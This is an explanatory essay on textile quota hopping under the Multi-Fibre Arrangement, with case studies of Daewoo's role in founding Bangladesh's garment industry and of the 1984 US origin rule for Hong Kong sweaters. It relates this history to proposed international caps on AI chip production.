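# Quota hopping under the Multi-Fibre Arrangement and what it means for caps on AI chip production

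## Country quotas for textiles and the idea of a cap on AI chips

Quota hopping is the practice of moving production to another country to use that country's unused quota or its freedom from quotas. Clothing makers did this from 1974 to 2004, when the United States, the European Community and other rich importers limited how much cloth and clothing each developing country could sell them. Manufacturers who had used up one country's quota placed orders or built factories in another. The limits were set under a treaty, the Arrangement Regarding International Trade in Textiles, usually called the Multi-Fibre Arrangement, and from 1995 under its successor, the Agreement on Textiles and Clothing.

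Since 2025, a few researchers who worry about the dangers of advanced AI have proposed a cap on the number of AI chips made worldwide. If governments divided the cap among countries, a chipmaker that reached its limit in one country might build its next factory in another with unused quota. The likelihood of this depends partly on how closely the cap would resemble the textile quotas.

### What a textile quota consisted of

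The textile quota system expanded as trade shifted to countries and fibres it did not cover. In the 1950s American mills complained about Japanese cotton goods, and the US government negotiated a limit on Japan's shipments for 1957 to 1961. Other countries then shipped more. *The Multifiber Arrangement, 1980-84* (Sweet, Cook and colleagues, 1985), a study for the US International Trade Commission, reports that American imports of cotton textiles rose from 492 million square yards in 1958 to 1.1 billion in 1960. Governments responded in 1961 and 1962 with multilateral arrangements for cotton. Mills and their suppliers turned to man-made fibres, and the Arrangement of 1974 brought cotton, wool and man-made fibres under one set of rules.

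A quota usually began with a bilateral agreement between an importing and an exporting government. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which set the general trade rules of the time, required a country to treat its trading partners alike. The Arrangement made an exception for textiles, so the United States could limit sweaters from Korea without limiting sweaters from Italy. By mid-1984 the United States had agreements with 28 countries and had imposed limits on three more without an agreement.

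Each agreement sorted goods into numbered categories by fibre and type. Category 347/348 covered cotton trousers, and category 645/646 covered sweaters of man-made fibre. The agreement set yearly limits for some categories, usually in dozens. Officials converted these quantities into a common unit, the square-yard equivalent, in which a dozen woven shirts counted as 24.

Annex B of the Arrangement set the growth of quotas at 6 percent a year or more, with lower rates for exceptional cases, and the exceptions became more common. When governments renewed the Arrangement in 1977, they allowed "reasonable departures" from its terms, and in 1981 they allowed even slower growth, especially for large suppliers. The limits on cotton trousers in the agreements that Sweet and colleagues list give an idea of the spread.

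| Exporter to the United States | Starting limit, dozens | Agreed growth per year | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong (1982) | 5,761,399 | 0.5% | 139 |
| Taiwan (1982) | 895,650 | 1.5% | 47 |
| China (1983) | 1,782,471 | 3.0% | 23 |
| Korea (1982) | 259,145 | 4.5% | 16 |
| Annex B standard | | 6.0% | 12 |

Most other countries with American agreements got quota growth of 6 or 7 percent. The European Community often held growth to 0.5 percent or less for a group of sensitive products that made up nearly half of its textile imports.

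Exporting countries could also shift some quota between categories and years. Annex B let a country exceed its limit in one category by 7 percent if it stayed within the total for all its limited categories. American agreements called this swing. A country could also use unused quota from the year before (carryover) or borrow from the year ahead (carryforward). Together these could raise a limit by up to 10 percent, of which carryforward could supply no more than 5. The American agreements varied these figures a little. Hungary, for example, borrowed 6 percent for its wool suit coats in 1983 and had a limit 6 percent lower in 1984 in return. China shifted 5 percent into cotton trousers in 1983, which raised its limit from 1,782,477 dozen to 1,871,601, and shipped exactly that many. Large suppliers such as China and Korea used these provisions heavily, while Colombia, Indonesia, Mexico and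 Sri Lanka did not use them that year.

The exporting government decided which of its firms could fill the quota, and an export licence soon had a price. *TNCs and the Removal of Textiles and Clothing Quotas* (2005), a study by UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, explains that quotas raised the price of goods by making them scarce. The difference went to whoever held the right to sell the quota, which was the government in some countries and the exporters in others. Hong Kong let firms trade licences fairly freely, so economists could use market prices to measure the value of the restriction. The introduction to the World Bank volume *Textiles Trade and the Developing Countries* (1990), by Hamilton and Will Martin, reports that the Hong Kong licences raised prices by an average of 42 percent in 1983–84, and by 14 percent for goods bound for the European Community in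 1981–83. In India, quota auctions in early 1989 showed increases of 32 percent for the United States, 28 percent for the Community, 19 percent for Sweden and 14 percent for Canada. Prices in both places varied a good deal from month to month.

Those prices are the incentive behind quota hopping. If an Indian maker would sell a shirt for $10 without a quota, a licence at 32 percent adds $3.20. A firm that has to buy the licence saves money by sewing the shirt in a country with spare quota, as long as the extra cost of working there, including freight, is less than $3.20. A firm that already holds licences has no reason to give them up. It can keep filling its quota at home and send only additional orders abroad.

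The Agreement on Textiles and Clothing phased out the quotas over ten years. Importing countries had to free 16 percent of their 1990 import volume from quotas in 1995, another 17 percent in 1998 and 18 percent in 2002, while the remaining quotas grew faster than before. They chose which products to free, starting with goods they had not restricted and leaving the tightest quotas to the end. They freed the last 49 percent on 1 January 2005, which removed one reason for sewing clothes in countries with spare quota.

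### The base-period rule

An importing government could add a limit where none existed. It first sent the exporting government a request for consultations, known in Washington as a "call", with a statement of the damage that the imports were causing or threatening to cause. The two governments then had 60 days to agree on a level, and if they failed, the importing government could impose one itself. Lawyers at the US Justice Department described these steps in a memorandum of December 1983, held in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's folder *JGR/Textiles (3 of 6)*. They noted that the test for damage was loose and that many bilateral agreements loosened it further by letting the importer act on a mere threat of damage. American officials made 18 calls in 1981 and 112 in 1983.

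The base-period rule in Annex B protected the exporter by setting a minimum for the new limit. The importer could not set the limit below the exporter's actual shipments in the twelve months ending two months before the month of the request, or three months before if the data came late. If a limit already existed, that limit was the minimum instead.

Suppose a country ships 50,000 dozen blouses one year and 200,000 the next, and the importing government then issues a call. The new limit must be at least 200,000 dozen. At the standard growth rate of 6 percent, it rises to 212,000 a year later and 224,720 the year after that. The country's quota thus depends on how fast its factories increased their shipments before the call. Manufacturers who arrived early and shipped a lot left their host country with a bigger quota than cautious ones would have.

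The Arrangement made allowances for countries with little or no export record. Where shipments had been negligible, the two governments had to agree on a "reasonable import level" that took account of the exporter's future possibilities. Under Article 6, importers were not to base quotas on past performance for developing countries that were new to a product. They were to allow those countries faster growth, and normally not to restrict very small exporters. These allowances were all subject to the condition that established suppliers should not suffer undue harm.

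### Why some countries had room

Quotas therefore restricted some countries much more than others. In 2001 they constrained 59 percent of China's clothing exports to the United States and 53 percent of those from Asia as a whole, according to estimates by the consulting firm Nathan Associates that UNCTAD reproduces. The figure was 14 percent for Caribbean countries with American trade preferences, 13 percent for African countries with such preferences, and 0.5 percent for Mexico and Canada, which had a free-trade agreement with the United States.

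This pattern had several causes. Importers bargained hardest with the suppliers they feared most, as the growth rates for trousers show. Preference laws then freed selected regions from quotas. The African Growth and Opportunity Act of 2000, for example, exempted clothing from eligible African countries from both quotas and tariffs if it met certain conditions. Exporters also changed while their quotas stayed in place. By the early 2000s, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Korea had moved into more valuable work and often left quota unfilled in some categories, while China, India and Pakistan were growing fast and reaching their limits more and more often.

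Large amounts of quota went unused much earlier, though. In 1980 the fourteen countries with American limits on cotton broadwoven fabric together used 43.5 percent of what they were allowed, while Korea and Taiwan used about 95 percent of theirs. The restriction therefore looked slack in total, even though Taiwanese mills had almost no quota left. Three years later the combined figure was still only 51 percent.

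Fill rates, which are shipments as a share of the quota, can mislead even for a single country. Economists often call a quota binding when its fill rate is above 90 percent, though Sweet and colleagues used 85 percent. But some agreements put an overall limit on top of the category limits. Kumar and Khanna, writing about India in Hamilton's volume, point out that the overall limit may be fully used while the categories under it still appear to have room. Some of the spare quota in the statistics was therefore unusable.

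### A limit on each exporter and none on the total

Each limit applied to one exporting country. Some countries had a limit on all their textile exports together, but no limit covered total US textile imports. The lack of an overall limit mattered most for quota hopping, because Sri Lanka could fill an order that Hong Kong could not, without reducing any other country's quota.

In December 1981 the White House confirmed to Senator Strom Thurmond that President Reagan wanted total textile imports to grow in line with the domestic market. But officials had no overall ceiling to adjust and could only add limits one country and one category at a time. Imports of cotton, wool and man-made fibre goods rose from 5.8 billion square-yard equivalents in 1981 to 9.8 billion in 1984, while the domestic market grew far more slowly.

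Relocation explains only part of that rise. Between 1980 and 1983, about 84 percent of the increase came from the 31 countries whose exports the United States already controlled. They could still export more through categories without limits, limits they had not yet filled, the yearly growth and the shifting allowances. Erzan, Goto and Holmes, in another chapter of Hamilton's volume, found that the Arrangement did hold back developing countries as a group, and that the unrestricted and less established exporters among them gained only slightly from the limits on their rivals. UNCTAD is more positive, crediting the quotas with giving some developing countries access to markets that they would probably not have reached otherwise. Both views can be right, because a shift that barely registers in world trade can create most of a small country's clothing industry. Vincent Cable, who studied Commonwealth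 exporters for the same World Bank volume, thought that factories founded on quota jumping were likely to have high costs and to struggle once the stimulus went away or the new host reached a limit of its own.

Producers also switched to fibres and products that the Arrangement did not cover, such as silk, linen and ramie. The value of American imports of clothing outside the limits rose by 131 percent between the first half of 1983 and the first half of 1984.

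### Hopping and transshipment

Two shipments of shirts can arrive in New York from the same unrestricted country, with the same label and the same owner, and only one of them may be lawful, depending on where the shirts were made.

In quota hopping, a manufacturer actually moves production to another country. A Hong Kong firm that has used up its quota opens a factory in a country with quota to spare and hires workers there to sew shirts. Customs officers count a product against the quota of its country of origin. Under the usual test, substantial transformation, that is the country where the product last became a new and different article. Shirts sewn in the new factory can pass this test as products of the new country. The Arrangement did not forbid manufacturers to open factories abroad.

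In transshipment, the firm makes the shirts in Hong Kong, sends them through the other country and falsely declares that they were made there. The goods should still count against Hong Kong's quota. Article 8 of the Arrangement committed governments to prevent circumvention by trans-shipment and re-routing. A government that suspected circumvention had to consult the others involved. If they could not settle the matter, it went to the Textiles Surveillance Body, a panel of a chairman and eight members whose recommendations were not binding. Some economists use "transshipment" more loosely, for goods routed legally through a third country, with a little work added on the way.

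That looser use reflects a real difficulty, because many arrangements fall between a complete factory and a change of label. In these, one country does most of the work and another finishes the job, and the origin rule determines whether they are treated like the factory or like the relabelling. American officials changed that rule more than once for this reason.

An importing government could use inspection and penalties against false labels. It could respond to a real factory only by making a call on the new host country, and the base-period rule then guaranteed that country a limit no lower than what the factory and its neighbours had recently shipped.

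### How an AI accelerator is made

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for training or running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is a common point of comparison, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. An accelerator combines parts from several kinds of factory.

The first step is wafer processing, in which a factory called a fab builds circuits layer by layer on a thin disc of silicon, the wafer. Machines repeatedly lay down a film of material, project a pattern onto it with light and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that supply it. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures other firms' designs, makes the processors for almost all leading accelerators.

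A processor of this kind has to fetch data extremely fast, so it needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of vertically stacked memory chips. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung of Korea, and Micron of the United States. In advanced packaging, the processor and several memory stacks are mounted side by side on a common base with very dense wiring, so that they work as one accelerator, ready for testing and assembly into servers. TSMC dominates packaging as well. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a review of proposed AI agreements for the Existential Risk Observatory, see no alternative to TSMC at a comparable scale or quality.

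People who want to limit AI hardware find this concentration attractive. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than twenty fabs are needed for AI chips, which makes output comparatively easy to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten go further, arguing that governments could halt all new production if necessary because there are so few fabs, packaging plants, memory makers and equipment suppliers. They think a secret fab for frontier chips is infeasible today, though this would change if dangerous systems came to need much less computing power.

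### Who proposes a production cap

Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues give the fullest outline of a cap in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). They propose that governments use licences to enforce ceilings on chip output, which would leave less hardware for large unmonitored training runs. Inspectors would physically audit factories, track production digitally, and compare each factory's records with its actual output and shipments. A violation could lead to an export ban, the closure of the factory or its exclusion from global supply chains.

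Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in the United States. They want governments to stop work towards AI that far exceeds human abilities until someone knows how to build it safely. Under their draft, inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the fab through memory, packaging and testing to a declared data centre, and production would stop at any plant where such tracking was not possible. The treaty's Executive Council could also limit yearly output, so it could set a cap later. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could take such decisions only by consensus. It would also have to approve every transfer of chipmaking equipment,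 even between member states, so a company could not equip a fab in another country without the agreement of both the United States and China.

Caps remain a minority idea even among people who favour strict controls. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found production caps in two, the two just described. Six of the eight include tracking chip production. The count should be treated with a little caution, because Koopmanschap also co-wrote the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and because the review left out papers that proposed only a single measure.

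Neither proposal sets a quota for each country and a rule for its growth, as the textile agreements did. Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* comes closest. It suggests that countries or blocs would allocate quotas to their own manufacturers and coordinate through an international agreement or an alliance of chip producers. Its examples are the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, but not China. It cites as models OPEC, whose members coordinate their oil production, and the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs according to expected legitimate use. The outline gives no formula for the size of each bloc's share, so it leaves open whether a state's quota would follow its recent output, as under Annex B.

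No cap on AI chip production appears to be in force anywhere. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. Existing government controls on the industry are mostly export controls, which restrict who may receive advanced chips and chipmaking machines but let chipmakers decide how many chips to produce.

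## Korean garment know-how moves to Bangladesh, 1978–1985

By the late 1970s Korean clothing makers were running out of room to expand in their largest markets. Quotas covered 73 percent of Korea's textile and clothing exports in 1981, according to *The Multi-Fibre Arrangement*, an essay from Trinity College Dublin, and Korean firms filled more than 90 percent of their American and British quotas from 1981 to 1987.

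In 1978 Bangladesh exported so few garments that importing countries had seen no reason to limit them. Its main export was jute, a fibre used to make sacks. The Daily Star's *Desh Garments*, an article by the daughter of the man who founded the garment export industry, counts nine small exporting workshops that year, which together earned barely a million dollars.

### Why Daewoo went to Bangladesh

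The fullest account of what followed is in *Export Catalysts in Low-Income Countries* (Rhee and Belot, 1990), a World Bank paper. Rhee and Belot call their case studies anecdotal and preliminary, though the Bangladesh chapter draws on company records and official trade figures as well as Rhee's interviews with people in the industry.

Daewoo, a Korean conglomerate, had started in 1967 as a clothing exporter. In 1978 textiles and clothing still made up about half of its $684 million in exports. Rhee and Belot think Daewoo went to Bangladesh mainly to keep selling Korean cloth. A shirt factory there would have to import its cloth and could buy it from Daewoo, along with machinery. The factory could then export the shirts to the United States as products of Bangladesh, without using any of Korea's quota.

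Daewoo's partner was Noorul Quader, a former senior civil servant who had become an agent for foreign companies. He visited Daewoo's branch in France and proposed a garment venture, though Rhee and Belot could not establish whether Daewoo had already approached the Bangladeshi government by then. In WGBH's radio report *Nixon and Kimchi* (2013), Quader's colleague Abdul Majid Chowdhury remembers touring a Korean factory full of women at sewing machines and then talking with the head of Daewoo for ten hours. Quader, whose new company was called Desh Garments, signed an agreement with Daewoo on 4 July 1978.

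### The contract

The agreement was to run for five years. Desh would own the factory and manage production. Daewoo would train Desh's staff in Korea for six months, sell Desh some machinery and install it, advise on production, supply cloth and sell the shirts abroad. Desh would pay a royalty of 3 percent of its sales, valued at ex-factory cost, for the training and supervision, and a commission of 5 percent of sales for the marketing. Daewoo provided no capital or loans except short-term credit on cloth and other supplies.

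Daewoo moved its way of making shirts to Bangladesh without owning a factory there. Rhee and Belot state that Daewoo and Desh decided against a joint venture, and the terms they list support this. Several accounts still call Desh a joint venture, including Desh Group's own history, *Desh Garments*, and WGBH reports that Daewoo agreed to invest. Quader's daughter also writes of a joint venture, but she adds that her father was the only investor in the plant, which cost $1.3 million.

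The fees can't have been worth much to Daewoo. Desh exported about $56,000 worth of shirts in the year to June 1980 and $616,000 the next year, then cancelled the contract on 30 June 1981. At a combined rate of 8 percent, Daewoo would have earned roughly $54,000 from those two years. Its own textile and clothing exports came to $447 million in 1980 alone. Any significant income would have come from the cloth and machines, which fits the motive that Rhee and Belot describe.

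### Training in Pusan and the first shirts

In October 1978 Quader advertised in the newspapers for recruits, and he chose about 130. None had made clothes in a factory before. They needed English and the equivalent of a junior college education, because Quader intended 97 to become line supervisors, 4 to become managers and only 29 to work on the line. Rhee and Belot count 14 women among the recruits, and Quader's daughter counts 18. Custom had kept women out of Bangladeshi factories, and Quader had to ask parents and husbands for permission.

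Accounts differ on how long the training lasted. Quader's daughter, Desh's own history and WGBH give six months, the length promised in the contract. But the timetable that Daewoo supplied to Rhee and Belot runs from 1 April to 30 November 1979, and the trainees went home that December. *An Inquiry into the Rapid Growth of the Garment Industry in Bangladesh* (Mottaleb and Sonobe 2011) also gives eight months. The partners seem to have agreed on six months and then extended the course to eight.

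Daewoo ran the course at its factory in Pusan. The trainees began with lectures and had one sewing machine for every twenty people, later one for every two. They then specialised in cutting, sewing, finishing or machinery, and spent about the last thirteen weeks making garments on Daewoo's production lines. They also saw how a large exporter bought its supplies, checked quality and dealt with foreign customers. Rhee and Belot consider this the most important part of the arrangement.

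Three Daewoo engineers travelled back with the trainees to install the machinery, and Desh began production in April 1980 with 450 machines and 500 workers. The former trainees ran three lines for export and used three more to teach new recruits. Daewoo sent fifteen people in all, for three to six months each, and the last left in March 1981.

Foreign buyers had never heard of Desh, so they ordered from Daewoo. The buyer's bank issued a letter of credit, a promise to pay once the seller presents documents proving shipment. Daewoo then opened a second letter of credit in Desh's favour. Desh sent the shirts straight to the buyer and collected its money from Daewoo, which took the risk of complaints about faulty goods.

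### Cloth without duty or cash

Almost everything in a Desh shirt came from abroad, but in 1980 the Bangladeshi government banned some imports, rationed others and charged high duties on the rest. It also strictly controlled foreign currency. Two administrative changes let garment makers get around these obstacles.

The first was the bonded warehouse, which let a factory that exported all its output import cloth duty-free and store it on its own premises. Under the usual system, customs officers had to stand at the gate. Now they made unannounced visits and checked the factory's records of cloth received and shirts shipped against fixed ratios of cloth to shirts.

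According to Quader's daughter, the second change came about because Desh could not import enough materials. In 1981–82 it was entitled to import 180 million taka's worth, but the licensing office allowed only 2.4 million, and she says the entire factory lay idle. The stoppage was probably short, since Desh's exports more than tripled that year. Desh had just given up its contract with Daewoo, whose credit had paid for the earlier cloth. Quader proposed to the governor of the central bank that a garment maker should be able to pledge its customer's letter of credit to a local bank, which would then open another letter of credit for the cloth supplier. This second letter would be payable 90 to 120 days later, by which time the money for the shirts should have arrived. Once this was allowed, exporters could buy cloth without foreign currency of their own.

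The company and Quader's daughter credit him with both systems. Rhee and Belot found no documents to settle the matter, but they think Daewoo's knowledge of similar arrangements in Korea played a large part.

The export figures in Rhee and Belot's chapter come from Bangladesh's Export Promotion Bureau for the country and from Desh for the company.

| Year to June | Bangladesh's clothing and textile exports, $ million | Share of all exports | Desh's exports, $ million | Desh's exports, pieces |
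|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | | | 0.06 | 43,200 |
| 1981 | 3.9 | 0.5% | 0.62 | 284,500 |
| 1982 | 7.5 | 1.2% | 1.95 | 758,800 |
| 1983 | 11.5 | 1.7% | 2.46 | 886,500 |
| 1984 | 31.9 | 3.9% | 4.40 | 1,770,000 |
| 1985 | 116.5 | 12.5% | | |
| 1986 | 132.2 | 16.1% | 2.79 | 1,145,500 |
| 1987 | 299.7 | 28.2% | 5.28 | 2,265,000 |

Desh accounted for about a quarter of Bangladesh's clothing and textile exports in the year to June 1982. Four years later its share was 2 percent, because hundreds of other firms had entered the business.

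### The trainees leave

Many of those firms employed people who had learned the trade at Desh. Rhee and Belot report that 115 of the 130 workers who trained in Korea left Desh at various times after the Daewoo contract ended and set up export firms that often competed with Desh. Quader's daughter puts the number at 15, but only for the first half of 1985. Mottaleb and Sonobe, who surveyed garment firms in 2005 and 2006, agree that almost all the trainees left within a few years. They add that many never opened factories and instead became traders, finding foreign buyers for new manufacturers who did not yet know how to find their own.

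For example, the shirt maker Mohammadi Apparels opened in January 1985 with 134 sewing machines and twelve former Desh employees, including its heads of production, marketing and administration. They trained 220 workers in two months, and Mohammadi began exporting in March. It paid off its start-up loan after about a year of operation.

Koreans helped as well. J. H. Koh, who had led Daewoo's team at Desh, stayed on at Daewoo's Dhaka office and supervised the installation of 70 to 80 production lines for new firms. In 1984 he resigned and opened his own company in Seoul, selling cloth and other materials to Bangladeshi factories and finding buyers for their clothes. About thirty other Korean firms did similar work. Some foreign companies, including the Korean clothing maker Youngone, invested directly, but in 1989 the Los Angeles Times' *Garment Industry Provides a Chance for Independence*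 described the industry as locally owned.

The government made entry easy by dropping the investment licence requirement in 1980, and according to Country Studies' *Ready-made Garments*, many owners recovered their entire investment within a year or two. Rhee and Belot put the number of factories at more than 700 in 1985. Other counts for about the same time are nearer 300 or 400. The gap may partly reflect the month of each count, since about four-fifths of the factories Rhee and Belot counted had opened that year.

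### The importers respond

The European Community's regulations show that it moved to limit Bangladeshi shirts in 1984, although Rhee and Belot write that the United States imposed quotas in 1985 and that Britain, France and Canada followed. The European Commission asked Bangladesh for talks in July 1984, after the shirts had passed a threshold in the Community's import rules. The talks failed, and the Commission asked again on 17 December. *Commission Regulation (EEC) No 3670/84* (1984) then set temporary limits at the levels the Commission had just asked Bangladesh to accept, and *Commission Regulation (EEC) No 657/85* (1985) set longer interim limits. The two sides agreed on annual limits in the summer of 1985, and *Commission Regulation (EEC) No 2183/85* (1985) made them law.

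| Period | France, shirts | Britain, shirts | How the Community set the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 1984 to 16 March 1985 | 350,000 | 300,000 | Unilaterally, during talks |
| 17 December 1984 to 31 July 1985 | 900,000 | 850,000 | Unilaterally, during talks |
| Calendar year 1985 | 1,800,000 | 2,200,000 | By agreement |
| Calendar year 1986 | 1,908,000 | 2,332,000 | By agreement, 6 percent growth |

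Bangladesh won higher limits by negotiating. Measured as a yearly rate, the agreed limit was about a quarter higher than the interim one for France and about 60 percent higher for Britain.

Canada wanted a much deeper cut, to an annual quota of 200,000 shirts. Its imports of Bangladeshi shirts had risen from 16,000 in 1983 to 750,000 in the first months of 1985 (Sabatier 1985, *Bangladesh Textile Exports*). Canadian shirt makers said they were not worried because the shirts made up only 2 percent of their market. Sabatier attributed the pressure for a quota to Korea, Hong Kong and Taiwan, which held quotas in Canada and did not want a cheaper rival there. At the same time, Canada was giving Bangladesh more aid than any other country, some of it for an organisation that trained rural women as textile workers. Canada put off the quota after a cyclone and floods struck Bangladesh in May and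 June 1985, but Rhee and Belot report that it eventually imposed one.

The American limits did the most damage, because about 80 percent of Bangladesh's clothing exports went to the United States. The two countries had no textile agreement in mid-1984. American imports of Bangladeshi clothing rose from $37 million in 1984 to $115 million in 1985, and shipments of eight products grew between 105 and 5,766 percent from 1983 to 1985. The United States imposed quotas on the fastest-growing products during 1985. Rhee and Belot do not give the limits by product, but they report that about 500 of the 700 factories had closed by the end of 1985 and that many owners defaulted on their bank loans.

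So many factories closed probably because most were too new to have shipped much during the base period. The base-period rule kept a new limit from falling below a country's recent shipments, but even a limit that matched the previous year's trade would have left these factories idle. National clothing and textile exports still rose by 13 percent in the year to June 1986, which suggests a sudden slowdown more than a collapse.

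The shock was brief. The two governments concluded an agreement on clothing in February 1986 (*Statement Regarding the Agreement Between The United States and Bangladesh*, Harvard Dataverse), and the United States raised the limits that year. About 300 factories reopened, and exports more than doubled in the year to June 1987. Manufacturers also looked for customers outside the United States. Mohammadi sold 30,000 dozen shirts a year to Norway, more than Norway allowed from all of Korea.

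The European limits soon stopped mattering. Rhee and Belot found that those in France and Britain were too high to restrict Bangladesh, and the agreed figures ran only to the end of 1986. Raihan writes in *Informal Institutions, the RMG Sector, and the Present Challenge of Export Diversification* that Bangladesh, as one of the world's poorest countries, later sold clothing to the European Community free of both quotas and duties. The United States kept its quotas and let them grow. Its limits for 1996, reproduced on the government site govinfo, allowed 2,470,896 dozen men's and boys' woven shirts of cotton and man-made fibre. Under an order from the Committee for the Implementation of Textile Agreements (1998), which set the American limits, the quota for cotton gloves rose from 975,182 dozen pairs in 1996 to 1,354,428 in 1999, or nearly 12 percent a year.

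Little is known about how Bangladesh divided the American quota among its factories. In 1987 Mohammadi's allotment was 27,000 dozen shirts, barely two months' work for its machines. Desh claims to have held the country's largest American and Canadian quotas for several years. This difference would fit a rule that favoured firms with a long export record, but two cases are too few to establish one, and Desh was also one of the largest factories, which could also explain its share.

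### Why the industry kept growing

Vincent Cable's doubts about factories founded on quota jumping proved partly right in Bangladesh. The industry struggled when its own exports were limited in 1985, but its exports grew faster after the quotas ended in 2005. Mottaleb and Sonobe put clothing exports at $5.2 billion for the year to June 2005 and $10.7 billion three years later. By 2018 they had reached $30.6 billion, and Raihan ranks Bangladesh second in the world for clothing exports.

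The quotas explain why Daewoo went to Bangladesh when it did, but little else about how the industry started there, because Bangladesh had been free of quotas since 1974 and had exported almost no shirts. Rhee and Belot think Daewoo might have come even without a quota problem at home, if Bangladesh had offered an equally good market for its cloth and expertise. They cannot test this, and their own account of Daewoo's motives counts against it.

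Quotas probably helped Bangladesh more in the 1990s, by holding back its competitors. Mottaleb and Sonobe cite several studies that found the United States treated Bangladesh more generously than India or Sri Lanka. In 2001–02 Bangladesh used 83 percent of its American quota, against 76 percent for China, 68 percent for India and 26 percent for Sri Lanka. Raihan argues that the quotas raised prices, giving Bangladeshi garment firms an income while they were still learning, an advantage no other industry in the country had.

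Low wages mattered throughout, but they had been just as low before 1978, when Bangladesh had no garment industry. In 1985 a Hong Kong garment worker earned about $200 a month, and a Bangladeshi worker less than a tenth of that, according to Sabatier. Twenty years later, textile and clothing wages in Bangladesh were still only half of China's, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *The World Bids Farewell to the Multifiber Arrangement*. Mottaleb and Sonobe similarly note that Turkey's clothing exports grew as fast as Bangladesh's, at wages far above those of the Philippines, whose industry declined. They give more weight than wages to the Korean training, the traders who passed it on, and the educated and wealthy people who entered the business after seeing Desh make money.

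A factory that imported all its cloth could hardly have worked without bonded warehouses and letters of credit, as Desh's trouble in 1981–82 showed, though these did not attract anyone to Bangladesh. It is less clear whether they would have been enough to build another industry. The government extended duty-free warehousing to leather goods and ceramics, and neither came close to matching clothing. But Raihan found that exporters outside the garment trade often could not get the benefits that official policy promised them.

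Bangladesh kept its duty-free access to the European Union after the quotas ended, and the EU bought 62.5 percent of its clothing exports in 2018. Until 2011, though, woven clothes qualified only if a Bangladeshi mill had also woven the cloth, and much of the cloth came from abroad. Knitwear makers could buy yarn and fabric at home. They grew much faster than the shirt makers from 1995, and in the year to June 2008 they earned more from exports than the shirt makers for the first time.

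## Chinese sweater panels joined in Hong Kong, and the American rule of 1984

Unlike the Korean shirt makers, who were running short of quota when Daewoo went to Bangladesh, Hong Kong's sweater makers had a large American quota but lacked cheap labour. Southern China, just across the border, had plenty of knitters, but China's quota for sweaters sold to the United States was small, especially for wool. Under the origin rules of the early 1980s, Hong Kong firms could join panels knitted in China and ship the sweaters on Hong Kong's quota.

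*The Implementation of the Country of Origin Regulations* (Gill, 1987), a law review article by a New York lawyer, describes how workers in southern China knitted sweater panels by hand and factories in Hong Kong joined them, finished the sweaters and packed them for the United States. American customs officers charged the sweaters to Hong Kong's quota. By 1985 about 80 percent of Hong Kong's knitwear reportedly came from panels knitted in southern China, according to Sweet and colleagues.

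The sweaters legally came from Hong Kong, so the importers did not need false labels, which were a separate problem. But most of the knitting had moved to China, which could have shipped only a fraction of those sweaters as Chinese goods.

### Why assembly decided origin

American courts used the substantial transformation test long before textile quotas existed. In a 1908 case involving the brewer Anheuser-Busch, the Supreme Court wrote that a change to a material counts as manufacture only if "a new and different article" emerges, with a distinctive name, character or use.

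Clothing makers divide their work into three steps called cut, make and trim. Workers cut sleeves, collars and front and back panels from cloth, sew them together in the "make" step, then snip off loose threads and add any decoration. Sewing turns the pieces into a garment with a new name and a new use, while trimming changes neither. Customs officials and courts therefore treated the country where the "make" step took place as the country of origin. They applied the same reasoning to a sweater joined from knitted panels.

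In 1982 the Court of International Trade, which hears American customs disputes, applied this test to a textile quota in *Cardinal Glove*. Workers in Hong Kong had made glove panels, and workers in Haiti had sewn them together. The court found that the sewing had substantially transformed the panels, so the gloves were exports of Haiti and the American quota agreement with Hong Kong did not cover them.

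Gill regards the assembly rule as settled law that importers were entitled to rely on. Judge Carman (1987), in *Mast Industries, Inc. v. United States*, a later case before the same court, described a "virtual regulatory vacuum" on the origin of textiles for quota purposes. Customs had issued no regulation and few rulings on the subject, and he thought importers had in effect been deciding for themselves how the quotas applied. The two descriptions are compatible, because the test was old but no regulation covered its use in counting goods against a quota.

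### The interim rule of August 1984

American sweater makers saw the Hong Kong trade as a way around the limits on China and pressed the government to stop it. According to Gill, they found an ally in the Committee for the Implementation of Textile Agreements, the interdepartmental group that ran the quotas. The committee was frustrated that the Customs Service applied the old test neutrally. On 9 May 1984 President Reagan ordered the Treasury, which then oversaw Customs, to write rules against circumvention of the textile agreements. Customs published interim regulations on 3 August, which took effect on 7 September.

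The new rule kept the idea of substantial transformation but added a condition: the new article had to result from a substantial manufacturing or processing operation. Customs officers would judge this by the costs of materials and labour, the time, skill and complexity involved, and the physical change in the goods. The rule also listed operations that could not confer origin by themselves:

- simple combining or packaging
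- joining otherwise completed parts by sewing, looping, linking or other means
- cutting cloth along lines already marked on it
- finishing processes such as dyeing, printing and showerproofing

The item on joining parts covered the sweaters. Joining the panels in Hong Kong no longer counted in deciding origin, so the last step that counted was the knitting, and the sweater became a product of China. But the rule applied to textiles from every country, so the same item also covered a shirt sewn in one country from pieces cut in another.

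Importers also had to declare where every material came from, what each country had done to it and what each operation cost. The export visa, a government's certificate that the goods were within its quota, now had to come from the country of origin even if the goods were shipped from another country. A sweater joined in Hong Kong from Chinese panels therefore needed a Chinese visa. In *New Textile Import Rules*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank, Hudgins (1984) pointed out that the rule did not cover garments whose parts came from two countries and were joined in a third. He added that Customs admitted it did not fully understand the implications.

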